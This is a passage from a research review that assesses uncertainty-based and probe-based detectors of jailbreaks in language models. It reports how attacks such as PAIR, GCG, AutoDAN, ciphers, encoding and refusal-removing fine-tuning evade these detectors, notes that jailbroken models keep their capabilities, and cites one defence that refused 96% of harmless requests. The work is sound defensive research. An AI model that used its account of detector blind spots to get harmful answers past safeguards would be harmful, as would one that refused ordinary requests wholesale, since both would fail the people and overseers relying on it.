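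Liu attributes the collapse to alignment, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In a test on 200 of the questions, the Qwen3 base model gave ten equivalent answers to 1.0% of them, and the aligned version did so for 28.5%. The rate in other model families was only 0.5% to 5.5%, so the large percentages describe Qwen3 more than aligned models in general. In one of the other families, most of the increase came from direct preference optimization, a training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers.

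Reply length could also matter for safety, because harmful answers are often much longer than answers to factual questions. Liu's results on the effect of length are mixed. In a test on 50 questions, lengthening the answers from 40 to 200 tokens reduced the rate of collapse from 32% to 8%. But in another test on 200 questions, the rate at 200 tokens was still 33.5%.

The study concerns factual errors and included no harmful requests. Its scoring would work the same way on them, because ten equivalent answers score zero whether they are mistaken, harmful or correct. Refusals probably become uniform at least as readily as factual answers, since safety training repeats them so often. But the study doesn't show that successful jailbreaks produce uniform answers. Token entropy's AUROC of 0.603 measures how well it separates false statements from true ones, so it doesn't suggest that token entropy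 would detect harmful answers.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports a more direct test. Trehan and Chopra had AI agents attempt four research projects, one of which tested semantic entropy as a jailbreak detector. The agents originally aimed to show an AUROC above 0.85, even against hard benign prompts. When the first experiment failed, they changed the project to investigate why. The resulting paper, *The Consistency Confound*, appeared at a 2025 conference that required AI systems as first authors.

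The agents tested Llama and Qwen models on two collections of harmful requests, JailbreakBench and HarmBench. Semantic entropy missed 85% to 98% of the harmful cases, but simpler measures of how much the replies varied did better. The paper attributes 73% to 97% of the misses to the models consistently giving stock refusals.

The miss rate includes harmful prompts that the model refused ten times, because the agents' plan compared harmful prompts with benign ones. These count as misses only if the goal is to detect harmful requests, since a detector of successful attacks should not flag a prompt that the model refused. The result is therefore strong evidence against using semantic entropy to recognise harmful requests, but much weaker evidence against using it to detect harmful answers that get through.

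The exact percentages also call for some caution. The agents grouped answers by vector similarity, whereas the original method checks whether answers imply one another, and the results were very sensitive to the settings. Trehan and Chopra report that people had to step in to identify degenerate outputs and statistically insignificant results. Conference reviewers also noted that the study covered a small range of models and did not compare the method with stronger defences.

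### Detectors built on consistency

NegBLEURT Forest began as an attempt to use disagreement between answers. Sleem, Francois and colleagues (2025), in *NegBLEURT Forest*, altered 161 harmful prompts by inserting, replacing or moving some of the text, and sampled ten replies to each altered version. They expected replies to vary more when an attack succeeded. For each set, they calculated every reply's average similarity to the other nine and kept the highest average:

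$$\mu_{\max} = \max_i \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} S(R_i, R_j)$$

Here R stands for a reply, n for the number of replies and S for a similarity score. A low value means that even the most typical reply differs from the rest.

Ordinary vector similarity could not separate successful attacks from failed ones, perhaps because "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that" use nearly the same words. NegBLEURT, a similarity model trained to detect negation, did better, but the two groups still overlapped when the alterations were large. Sleem and colleagues also acknowledge that a prompt that always succeeds should produce similar replies, so their method could miss it. Semantic entropy has the same limitation.

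The final detector in effect checks whether the model refused, without comparing repeated answers. It takes one reply, extracts the sentence that sounds most like a refusal or apology, and compares it with about 50 stock refusals. Isolation Forest, an algorithm that looks for points that are easy to separate from the rest, then determines whether the reply is an outlier.

On the unaltered prompts, it caught every successful attack on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The published precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 20% of failed attacks on Llama 2 and 17% on Gemma 2. When the researchers altered a quarter of each prompt, it caught 75% to 95% of successful attacks.

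All 161 prompts were harmful, so there is no false positive rate for harmless requests. This is a serious gap because a soup recipe doesn't resemble a refusal either, and the detector would presumably flag it unless it ran only on requests already identified as harmful by some other means.

The component tests also suggest that the comparison with refusals is the useful part. Removing the NegBLEURT scores lowered the F1 from 0.87 on both models to 0.76 on Llama 2 and 0.77 on Gemma 2. Sleem and colleagues compared their results with JailGuard, an earlier detector that does look for differences between replies to altered copies of a prompt. It caught only 8% of successful attacks on Llama 2 and 42% on Gemma 2. They caution that JailGuard is hard to reproduce because its thresholds are unclear, so better settings might have improved its results.

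DoubtProbe uses a different kind of consistency, between a request and a reconstruction of it. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DoubtProbe*, reason that a disguised request may lose important parts when a model tries to summarise its structure. The structural check has three steps:

1. A language model breaks the request into labelled pieces of content.
2. A second call to the model rebuilds the request from those pieces, without seeing the original.
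3. A third call compares the two versions and looks for missing or weakened content.

In parallel, DoubtProbe runs a semantic audit, which prompts the model to judge directly whether the original request is unsafe. It blocks the request if the request fails either check. With Qwen2.5-72B, the average attack success rate across the benchmarks fell from 23.7% to 3.3%. The system refused 2.2% of ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval and 1.6% of the hard benign prompts from OR-Bench.

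Yin and colleagues also tested each check alone. The table includes DAN prompts (role-play jailbreaks shared online), PAIR and CodeAttack, which hides requests in code-like structures.

| Version | Average attack success | DAN | PAIR | CodeAttack | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 23.7% | 42.8% | 45.1% | 15.2% | 0.1% |
| Structural check only | 10.8% | 42.3% | 34.2% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
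| Semantic audit only | 6.0% | 32.6% | 4.9% | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| Both | 3.3% | 24.9% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 1.9% |

The semantic audit accounts for most of the detection on average and nearly all of it against fluent attacks. Adding the structural check made no difference on PAIR prompts. The structural check is clearly better against CodeAttack, which disguises a request by how it arranges the text. Like the token scores, the structural check seems to detect the disguise rather than the harm.

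In the DAN column, the structural check alone reduced successful attacks by only half a percentage point, but adding it to the audit reduced them by another 7.7 points. The combined system could not gain that much if each check gave the same verdicts and the model gave the same replies in every run. Some of the difference is probably random variation, so small gaps between the versions may not mean much.

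Attacks that could adjust their prompts in response to DoubtProbe succeeded more often than the fixed attacks. Three automated methods succeeded on 4%, 10% and 22% of 100 harmful goals. The most successful was a version of AutoDAN, which writes readable prompts.

### The cost of extra answers

Semantic entropy with ten samples requires ten extra generations if the user receives a separately generated answer. Liu puts the total computation at about 11 times that of a single answer. Grouping the answers adds to this, because if no two of the ten match, there are 45 pairs to compare, and checking whether one answer implies the other in each direction takes up to 90 judgments. Running the generations in parallel reduces the delay but not the amount of computation.

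Drawing fewer samples takes less compute but gives less reliable results. When Larsen drew samples from the 20 replies by Llama 3.1 8B, one reply matched the majority label for 92.5% of requests, three gave the same majority for 95.1%, and ten for 97.8%. Those figures concern the model's usual behaviour, and detecting a rare harmful answer takes more samples. If a response has a 5% probability, it takes 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

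In Yin and colleagues' tests, DoubtProbe added only 5% to response time because its checks ran while the model was writing its answer, but it makes four extra model calls for each request. SmoothLLM, one of the voting defences in *Breaking the Assumptions*, took about 14 times as long as the undefended model. In Yin and colleagues' tests, it had the lowest average attack success rate of any defence, at 0.4%, but it also refused 96% of harmless requests.

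To save compute, developers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict semantic entropy without sampling any answers. But even a perfect probe would predict zero entropy for a model that always gives the same harmful answer.

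## Uncertainty inside the network's layers

The probabilities that a model uses to choose a word come from its last layer, after the prompt has passed through dozens of others. A detector that reads earlier layers can score a prompt before the model writes anything, and it might find signs of danger that the last layer no longer shows. The detector needs access to the model's internal state, so a company can run one on its own models, but an outsider can't do so through a commercial interface.

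### The logit lens

Inside a language model, each token of the prompt has a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that every layer updates in turn. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a table called the unembedding matrix to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the hidden state from a middle layer and skips the layers in between. If h is the hidden state at position t after layer ℓ, and W is the unembedding matrix, the lens gives the probabilities

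$$p_t^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\left(W h_t^{(\ell)}\right)$$

This is roughly the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers did nothing. It can mislead, because training doesn't require a middle layer to produce states in a form that suits the matrix. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues concede this in *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) and suggest a lens fitted to that layer.

They used the plain logit lens to calculate token entropy at every position in a prompt. This gives an entropy trace, a series of numbers that shows how the model's uncertainty changes over the prompt. They recorded traces at eight evenly spaced layers in each of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7b. One pass through the prompt produces all eight traces for a model.

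Some of their measures describe the level of a trace, such as its average or highest entropy, and others describe its direction. Kendall's τ compares every pair of positions and is +1 if entropy always rises and −1 if it always falls. Monotonicity, as the main text defines it, is the share of steps between neighbouring tokens in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. That direction was down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma, so the researchers had to estimate it for each model from separate data.

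### Level against direction

The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and the harmless ones from UltraChat and the benign part of WildJailbreak, which gave six pairs of datasets. As a control, the researchers also used hard benign prompts from JailbreakBench. The table shows AUROCs at a layer about 69% of the way through each model.

| Measure and data | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
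|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy, UltraChat and AdvBench | 0.669 | 0.889 | 0.617 |
| Monotonicity, UltraChat and AdvBench | 0.971 | 0.939 | 0.741 |
| Monotonicity, mean of six pairs | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Kendall's τ, mean of six pairs | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
| Monotonicity, mean with hard benign prompts | 0.348 | 0.347 | 0.436 |

Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the useful signal is the direction in which uncertainty changes, not its level, and that this signal is strongest in the middle layers. Results in their appendix make both conclusions look less secure. At the last layer they traced, average entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.912 on Llama and 0.919 on Qwen, not far below the best results for monotonicity. On Gemma, the highest entropy in the trace scored 0.842 and monotonicity scored 0.759 at the same layer. All the values in the appendix tables are above 0.5, so the researchers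 probably chose whichever direction worked for each measure. Doing so inflates the scores of weak measures but makes little difference to strong ones.

Where the signal appears in the network is also less clear than the summary suggests. On Llama, monotonicity scored 0.931 at layer 4 of 32 and stayed between 0.926 and 0.947 through layer 26. The highest entropy at layer 0 scored 0.930. The model has done very little processing by then, so this measure must depend mostly on which tokens the prompt contains and how many.

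### Prompt length and hard benign prompts

With the hard benign prompts, AUROC fell below chance on all three models. Nikolenko and colleagues say this confirms that the signal reflects a prompt's structure, not its harmfulness. They describe the JailbreakBench prompts as crafted to resemble harmful ones in structure, but the four they print are simple one-sentence requests of 8 to 11 words, such as "Explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste."

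Prompt length could explain much of the pattern. The appendix defines monotonicity differently from the main text, as the upward movement in a trace divided by all its movement. The published scores seem to follow the appendix. An 11-word prompt has a monotonicity of 0.297, and no whole number of steps out of 10, 11, 12 or 13 gives that share. If U is the sum of all the rises in entropy and D the sum of all the falls, then U − D is the net change from the first value to the last, and

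$$\frac{U}{U+D} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{H_{\text{last}} - H_{\text{first}}}{U+D}\right)$$

The total movement U + D grows as the prompt gets longer, but the net change can't exceed the maximum possible entropy. A long prompt therefore scores close to one half, regardless of its topic. Suppose entropy falls by 5 nats overall and moves up or down by an average of 1.5 nats per step. The score is 0.33 with 10 steps and 0.48 with 100 steps. A threshold between these scores would separate short prompts from long ones.

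This would explain several results. AdvBench requests are mostly single short sentences, while many UltraChat and WildJailbreak prompts are much longer. StrongREJECT requests tend to be longer than those in AdvBench, and they were the hardest to separate from UltraChat on all three models. When the harmless prompts were the short ones from JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT requests looked safer than the harmless prompts, with an AUROC of 0.090 on Llama and 0.123 on Qwen. Gemma's opposite direction would also fit if entropy at that layer tends to rise over the first few words. The explanation is a conjecture, because the study leaves comparisons with length and perplexity to future work. A classifier given only the number of tokens would be a quick test.

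Safety training probably doesn't explain the signal. The study's file names for Llama and Gemma are those of the versions with pretraining only, without the "Instruct" or "it" that marks the assistants. Qwen3-8B appears to have had safety training. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it resisted 66.7% of attacks without any added defence. Yet monotonicity had the same mean AUROC on Llama and Qwen. A signal that is equally strong without safety training can't come from a conflict between helpfulness and refusal, or from distance to the safety data.

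The study also provides little evidence about jailbreaks, although its title mentions them. Its harmful datasets consist mostly of plain harmful requests, and the researchers did not check whether the models would have answered any of them.

### Attention entropy

Dang and colleagues measure the entropy of something else. At each position, a model draws on earlier tokens through attention heads, and each head spreads weights that add up to one over those tokens. Attention entropy is high when the weights are spread evenly and low when a head concentrates on a few tokens. With K tokens to choose from, the normalised version is

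$$H(p) = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

A head's normalized attention entropy runs from 0, when all the weight is on one token, to 1, when every token gets the same weight. It doesn't measure uncertainty about the next word, because a head may need to draw on the whole prompt even when the model's prediction is almost certain.

The researchers compared attention entropy with ordinary uncertainty measures by recording six signals on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model received 650 jailbreak prompts from seven types of attack and 550 hard benign prompts from XSTest and OKTest, and wrote up to 32 tokens in reply to each. A signal counted as detecting an attack if it crossed its threshold at any step. The researchers set the thresholds so that at most 5% of the harmless prompts used for calibration would trigger an alert at any point in the reply. The table shows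 the share of attacks detected by a given step, averaged over models and attack types. The first step comes before the model writes anything.

| Signal | Step 1 | Step 4 | Step 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy | 36.0% | 45.5% | 75.1% |
| Accumulated change in attention entropy, direction adjusted | 41.8% | 64.9% | 77.3% |
| Change in attention entropy, scaled by its recent variation | 0% | 39.9% | 43.6% |
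| Size of the change in attention entropy, ignoring direction | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Token entropy | 4.9% | 8.2% | 16.0% |
| One minus the highest token probability | 2.7% | 4.9% | 14.8% |

The two measures of uncertainty about the next token detected few attacks. Even after 32 tokens, token entropy had detected an average of only 16% across 21 combinations of model and attack, at a threshold meant to flag up to 5% of harmless prompts. The highest token probability did slightly worse. Both did much worse than the reply-side detectors, perhaps because the harmless prompts were harder and because an alert depended on a single step instead of an average over several tokens.

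No single version of attention entropy was best for every attack. On Qwen and Gemma, attention entropy detected many prompts early from AIM (a role-play template), ReNeLLM (which nests requests inside other tasks) and a multilingual attack. The scaled change quickly detected many Cipher prompts on all three models.

Some of this may again be due to length. The researchers calculated attention entropy over the most recent 128 tokens. Language models often put a large share of their attention on the first token, which is inside that window only when the prompt is short. XSTest questions are short and many jailbreak templates are long, so the measure could differ between them for reasons unrelated to the attack. Testing long harmless prompts would have shown whether it does.

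In another of their tests, the results depended heavily on the choice of harmless prompts. Attention entropy separated AdvBench requests from GSM8K's school mathematics problems with an AUROC close to 1.0 at the best layers. When harmless instructions replaced the mathematics problems, the AUROC fell to about 0.5 or below at many layers. Nikolenko and colleagues' measure failed in much the same way, although the two studies measured different kinds of entropy.

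Dang and colleagues built the comparison around a defence, also called TERM, which uses attention entropy to control the model as it writes. When attention becomes more spread out than it was over the end of the prompt, TERM weakens or reverses what one layer adds to the hidden state. On Llama-3.1-8B, TERM raised the average share of attacks resisted from 38.1% to 97.0% and lowered refusals of hard benign prompts from 5.6% to 1.4%. When TERM did not compare each reply with its own prompt, the model refused 77.8% of the hard benign prompts.

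When the researchers used the accumulated attention-entropy signal as a detector in its original direction, with high values triggering alerts, it caught almost no attacks. The 77.3% in the table comes from a version with an adjusted direction. The monitoring formula differs a little from the one in the defence, but TERM probably works more by changing the model's computation than by recognising dangerous requests.

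### Turbulence between layers

The conflict hypothesis suggests another place to look. If safety training and helpfulness pull a model in different directions, its hidden state might change course more abruptly from layer to layer. Rahman (2025), in *The Laminar Flow Hypothesis*, calls this semantic turbulence. For the last token of a prompt, Rahman calculates how much the direction of the hidden state h changes between neighbouring layers:

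$$v_\ell = 1 - \frac{h_\ell \cdot h_{\ell+1}}{\|h_\ell\|\,\|h_{\ell+1}\|}$$

Turbulence is the variance of these values over the middle 80% of the layers. It is high when some layers turn the state sharply and others hardly at all.

Average turbulence was 75.4% higher for jailbreaks than for harmless prompts on Qwen2-1.5B, but 22.0% lower on Gemma-2B. Rahman attributes the increase on Qwen to a conflict between safety and helpfulness, and the decrease on Gemma to a reflex in which the model detects the attack early and settles on a refusal.

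Rahman's hypothesis predicted the rise but not the fall. With the reflex explanation added, it can explain a change in either direction. The study doesn't independently measure whether a model is in conflict. It also used only ten harmless and ten jailbreak prompts. The harmless ones included short factual questions, such as one about the capital of Bangladesh, while the jailbreaks included role-play and claims of special developer access. The study didn't control for length or style, so either could have caused the difference. A better test would compare attacks that a model answers about half the time, where the conflict should be greatest, with attacks that it always answers or always refuses.

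### Entropy probes with safety information

Semantic entropy is zero whether a model always refuses or always gives the same harmful answer. In *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes*, Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) therefore used an entropy score that also takes safety into account. They grouped a model's responses by meaning to calculate the score, then trained small neural networks to predict it from several of the model's layers. These probes run before the model writes its first token.

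The best probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.989 and an accuracy of 96.7% on 9,697 harmful and 7,000 harmless prompts. Labelling every prompt harmful would have given an accuracy of 58%. The probes needed about a hundredth of the computation used by defences that sample several answers.

The result is impressive for a single small model, but the word "entropy" in the name may overstate the role of uncertainty. Safety weighting supplies the information that semantic entropy lacks. Measuring entropy's contribution would require comparing these probes with others trained on the same hidden states and simple safety labels. Other researchers have trained such probes on different data, and some of the probes perform about as well.

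### Probes trained to recognise harm

Probes trained directly on labelled examples don't need a theory of uncertainty. *AISA* (2026) used 16 attention heads in models of about seven billion parameters and matched GPT-5-mini's ability to detect harmful prompts. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on how strongly a prompt's last token attends to a fixed marker inserted near the start of the input. The classifier separated harmful from harmless prompts in a held-out test set with an AUROC of 0.985.

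*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead follows a prompt through the layers and records which known harmless prompts lie closest to it at each one. A jailbreak tends to start near harmful requests and move towards harmless ones. On Llama 2 7B, the detector caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary harmless prompts and 2% of hard benign ones, and it needed no jailbreaks for training. It did much better on hard benign prompts than entropy traces did. But the hard benign prompts were not disguised, so the detector may be responding partly to the disguise in jailbreaks.

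Luo and colleagues tested this problem by encoding prompts in three simple ways, including Base64. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, their harm score had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89, while the entropy of the text's characters, which can be computed without a language model, reached at least 0.997. When they encoded the harmless prompts too, the harm score's AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52. The first comparison alone would have made it seem that the harm score could detect harmful requests despite the encoding.

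### Predicting which attacks succeed

A probe can also learn to predict whether an attack will work. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods. They ran the attempts on five models and used an automated judge to label each reply. Then they trained probes on the hidden state of the prompt's last token, using equal numbers of successful and failed attempts.

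When the test attacks came from the same methods as the training attacks, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% accurate on the other two. The researchers then held each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Accuracy on the held-out method was often worse than guessing, and the average was usually below 70%. The probes transferred consistently better on Ministral 8B, which the researchers describe as lacking safety fine-tuning. Candogan and colleagues' classifier, which used probabilities from the reply instead, had similar trouble with unfamiliar attacks. Different attacks evidently succeed in ways that produce different patterns, both inside the model and in its output.

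Luo and colleagues tested whether a score trained to recognise harm can also predict whether a jailbreak will succeed. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, put each into a jailbreak template, and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer both the original and templated versions. The templates raised the number of harmful answers from 5 to 27. They also made the harm score worse at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, lowering its AUROC from 0.936 to 0.803.

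Among the 100 disguised harmful requests, the score ranked successful attacks above failed ones with an AUROC of only 0.220 (95% interval 0.109 to 0.343). Successful attacks usually scored as less harmful than failed ones. A filter based on the score, with a threshold that flagged 5.7% of harmless prompts, blocked 31 of the 73 failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones. The filter prevented some harm, but it mainly blocked requests the model would have refused anyway.

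The likely reason is that the score and the model's refusals depend on some of the same internal features. If the model recognises a request as harmful, it refuses, so the harmful requests it answers are those it failed to recognise. Plain requests showed the same reversal, with an AUROC of 0.128, though only five of them succeeded. Mistral answered 68% of plain harmful requests, so recognising harm seems to have had less influence on its replies. Its own harm score predicted success with an AUROC of 0.470, close to chance.

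Luo and colleagues have a related hypothesis, that disguising a request weakens the features behind the harm score and separately changes whether the model complies. Their success labels are also uncertain. A second automated judge counted only 14 of the 27 attacks as successful, although the AUROC was still 0.220 with that judge's labels. Across seven stronger attacks, the reversal was clear for some, such as GCG and AutoDAN, and weak or absent for others.

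The failure occurred even though the model's internal features contained the relevant information. When the researchers trained a classifier on the same features but with success as the label, its AUROC was 0.930 on the disguised harmful requests. It scored 0.875 on types of template that it had not seen in training, much better than Kirch and colleagues' results would suggest, but those templates may have resembled one another more than Kirch and colleagues' attacks did. Accuracy also depends on the threshold, which can transfer badly even when the score still ranks requests well. When Luo and colleagues applied their harm score to WildJailbreak, its AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.850, but its F1 at a fixed threshold fell from 0.925 to 0.559.

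They also tested whether perplexity predicts success, using 350 WildJailbreak prompts, 133 of which had obtained a harmful answer. Perplexity was no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.487. Their harm score had an AUROC of 0.359, so it again tended to rank successful attacks below failed ones. The guard model Llama Guard scored 0.625, a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.651, and the classifier trained on success scored 0.725.

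## Harmful answers given with confidence

A detector based on uncertainty will miss a harmful answer that the model gives with confidence. This can happen in three ways. The answer may be correct, in which case the same knowledge makes it useful to an attacker and gives the model high confidence. The model may retain little of its refusal training, so refusal is no longer a likely alternative to answering. Or the answer may be false, and the model's confidence misleads the person who asked.

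### Correct and dangerous answers

Harmful instructions are usually most dangerous when they are correct, but researchers designed most uncertainty measures to find wrong answers. If jailbreaks made answers much less accurate, those answers would probably be less certain too, and a detector might flag them. The usefulness of uncertainty as a signal therefore depends partly on how often jailbroken answers are correct.

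This is hard to measure directly, because grading instructions for a bomb takes an expert. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around the problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, applied eight kinds of jailbreak, and graded the answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, so that the model's own safety training made it refuse. If A₀ is the original model's accuracy and A_J is the accuracy of the jailbroken answers, leaving out refusals, the jailbreak tax is

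$$\text{tax} = \frac{A_0 - A_J}{A_0}$$

The tax varied widely. On Llama 3.1 70B, PAIR reduced accuracy on school mathematics by as much as 91%, which would take it from 93.9% to about 8%. Prompts filled with example exchanges lowered accuracy very little, as did fine-tuning that undid the refusals. An attack's success rate had no clear relation to its tax. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a similar method obtained answers more than 99% of the time, and no attack lowered accuracy by more than 26%.

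More capable models seem to lose less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models with five sets of science questions. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, but Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when its thinking time was unlimited. The strongest attack in the study reduced Opus's accuracy by just 2% in that same setting.

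Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement between the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1. The choice of attacks may explain the difference. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested used ciphers, which the smaller Claude models often failed to decode. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and reported the best result for each jailbreak, to imitate a persistent attacker. An attacker who tried only once would probably lose more accuracy.

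The loss also depends on the type of question. Across all the models, it averaged 12.0% on a biology test that needs almost no reasoning and 21.8% on the test that needs the most. In a preliminary experiment where the model worked as an agent on a longer task, the loss was 40%. Jailbroken answers may therefore be more reliable when an attacker needs a fact than when the attacker needs help with a complicated project.

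When jailbreaks reduce accuracy as little as they do for Opus 4.6, even a perfect detector of wrong answers would be a poor detector of jailbreaks. Suppose a model normally gets 85% of questions right and a jailbreak lowers that by 7.7%, to about 78.5%. The detector would miss every correct jailbroken answer. It would flag 21.5% of jailbroken answers and 15% of normal ones, for an AUROC of only 0.53.

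The wording of the prompt doesn't help much here either. GCG strings have extremely high perplexity, yet they reduced the Claude models' accuracy by almost nothing. Attacks that added more tokens to the prompt tended to reduce accuracy more (correlation 0.69). After accounting for length, Zhu and colleagues found no significant relation between prompt perplexity and the loss of accuracy.

Both studies measured accuracy, not uncertainty, so the link to confidence is an inference. The inference is fairly safe for multiple-choice questions, where a model that knows the answer tends to put most of its probability on one option. It is less safe for long instructions, which can have high token entropy because there are many correct ways to word them. But this is also true of harmless instructions, such as a soup recipe, so this entropy wouldn't distinguish them from dangerous ones.

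### Models that no longer refuse

Under the conflict hypothesis, uncertainty comes from competition between refusing and answering. Fine-tuning can remove that competition. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, so this can happen without anyone intending harm.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) measured how harmful fine-tuning changed token probabilities in five models. It estimated the probability that a reply would open with one of 22 typical refusal phrases. Before fine-tuning, this probability was between 0.52 and 0.92 across the models. Fine-tuning reduced it to between 0.03 and 0.07.

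The entropy that this choice can contribute follows from those figures:

| Probability of opening with a refusal | Entropy of the choice between refusing and answering |
|---|---|
| 0.52 | 1.00 bits |
| 0.92 | 0.40 bits |
| 0.07 | 0.37 bits |
| 0.03 | 0.19 bits |

If the probabilities are averages over many requests, the entropies calculated from them are upper limits. An average of 0.52 could come from a model that is certain to refuse about half of the requests and certain to answer the rest. The most cautious model before fine-tuning and the least damaged model afterwards have nearly the same entropy, even though the first usually refuses and the second almost always answers.

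Harmful fine-tuning also seems to remove the conflict from the network's intermediate layers. When the researchers examined the token predictions of individual layers, they found refusal-related predictions in the original model's later layers. After the fine-tuning, those layers produced affirmative and code-related predictions instead.

Refusal probability is only one part of a reply's uncertainty, and a better test would compare token entropy on the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. SENTRY gave near-benign scores to plain harmful requests on models that answered most of them, which suggests that entropy after fine-tuning would also be near its benign level. *Safety Instincts* (2025) reports that harmful answers have higher token entropy than refusals across many models and attacks. This is consistent with SENTRY's scores because the gap depends on predictable refusals,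 which models that answer most harmful requests rarely give.

A model can stop refusing harmful requests and still represent them differently from harmless ones. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied probes trained on the original models, unchanged, to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of at least 0.9987 in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

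How well the distinction survived at that token had no clear relation to how much more often a model complied. At the last token of the chat template, just before the reply, the models that had lost some of their refusals kept a median of only 38% of the original separation. The information about harm was evidently still present when the model finished reading the request, but less of it reached the start of the reply.

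This favours probes trained to recognise harm over any measure of uncertainty, at least for models that no longer refuse harmful requests. However, the scores are nearly perfect, so the two kinds of request were probably easy to tell apart. Luo and colleagues' harm score fell to chance when they encoded both kinds of prompt.

A model can also remain competent after its refusals are removed. In Nikolić and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning was among the attacks that reduced answer quality the least, and *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found that another way of removing refusals preserved the quality of ordinary answers even better. A user can ask such a model a dangerous question plainly and may get a correct answer that shows no indecision, and the request contains no strange wording for a filter to detect.

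### False answers given with certainty

People usually call a model's false statements hallucinations, and much of the work on detecting them assumes that the model is uncertain when it makes them. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, tested this assumption in the case where it should be most likely to hold, when the model knows the right answer. They call the exceptions CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". An answer counts as CHOKE if it passes three checks:

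1. The model consistently answers the original question correctly, including when its answers are sampled at random.
2. It gives a wrong answer when the same question comes in a slightly different setting.
3. Its certainty in the wrong answer exceeds a threshold.

One setting imitated a child asking for help with a school project. The other described two students, Alice and Bob, preparing for a test, and contained a few deliberate spelling mistakes. The questions came from two general-knowledge datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Gemma 2 27B.

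Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. They set the threshold using equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and the figure would have been higher if they had used the natural mixture, in which wrong answers are rare.

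Instruction tuning made Mistral more confident in its wrong answers. In the child setting, about 20% of the base model's wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned model's had a probability of at least 0.9. The larger Gemma 2 27B was about as certain of its wrong answers as the 9B model, and sometimes slightly more certain.

These errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. Of the TriviaQA questions that Llama got wrong with high certainty (measured by first-token probability) in at least one of the two settings, 27.4% were high-certainty errors in both. Random groups of wrong answers of the same size overlapped by only 3.6%.

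The range of 10% to 40% is a share of the model's wrong answers to questions it can answer, not of all its answers, so it doesn't show how often a user should expect a confident error. The Alice and Bob results are also harder to interpret because, in that setting, most students get no more than three of four questions right and Bob only needs to pass. A model might therefore give a wrong answer because it fits the character. The child setting has no such hint, so its results are more convincing.

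The study understates the problem in another respect, because it leaves out errors that the model consistently believes. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) calls a false answer a "delusion" when the model's estimated belief in it exceeds a threshold. It reports that delusions are harder to eliminate than ordinary hallucinations and persist when the model is given evidence against them.

Most wrong answers to trivia questions are harmless, but a wrong answer about a drug dose could be dangerous. None of the three certainty measures depends on how much harm an error could do. A dangerous error isn't necessarily a lie, since a model can wrongly answer a question it is able to answer correctly and show no sign of trying to deceive.

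### Guessing in current models

The models in that study are small and fairly old. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from a company that compares AI models, gives a more current picture. It includes a hallucination rate, which measures how often a model answers incorrectly when it doesn't give the right answer:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

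The rates below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

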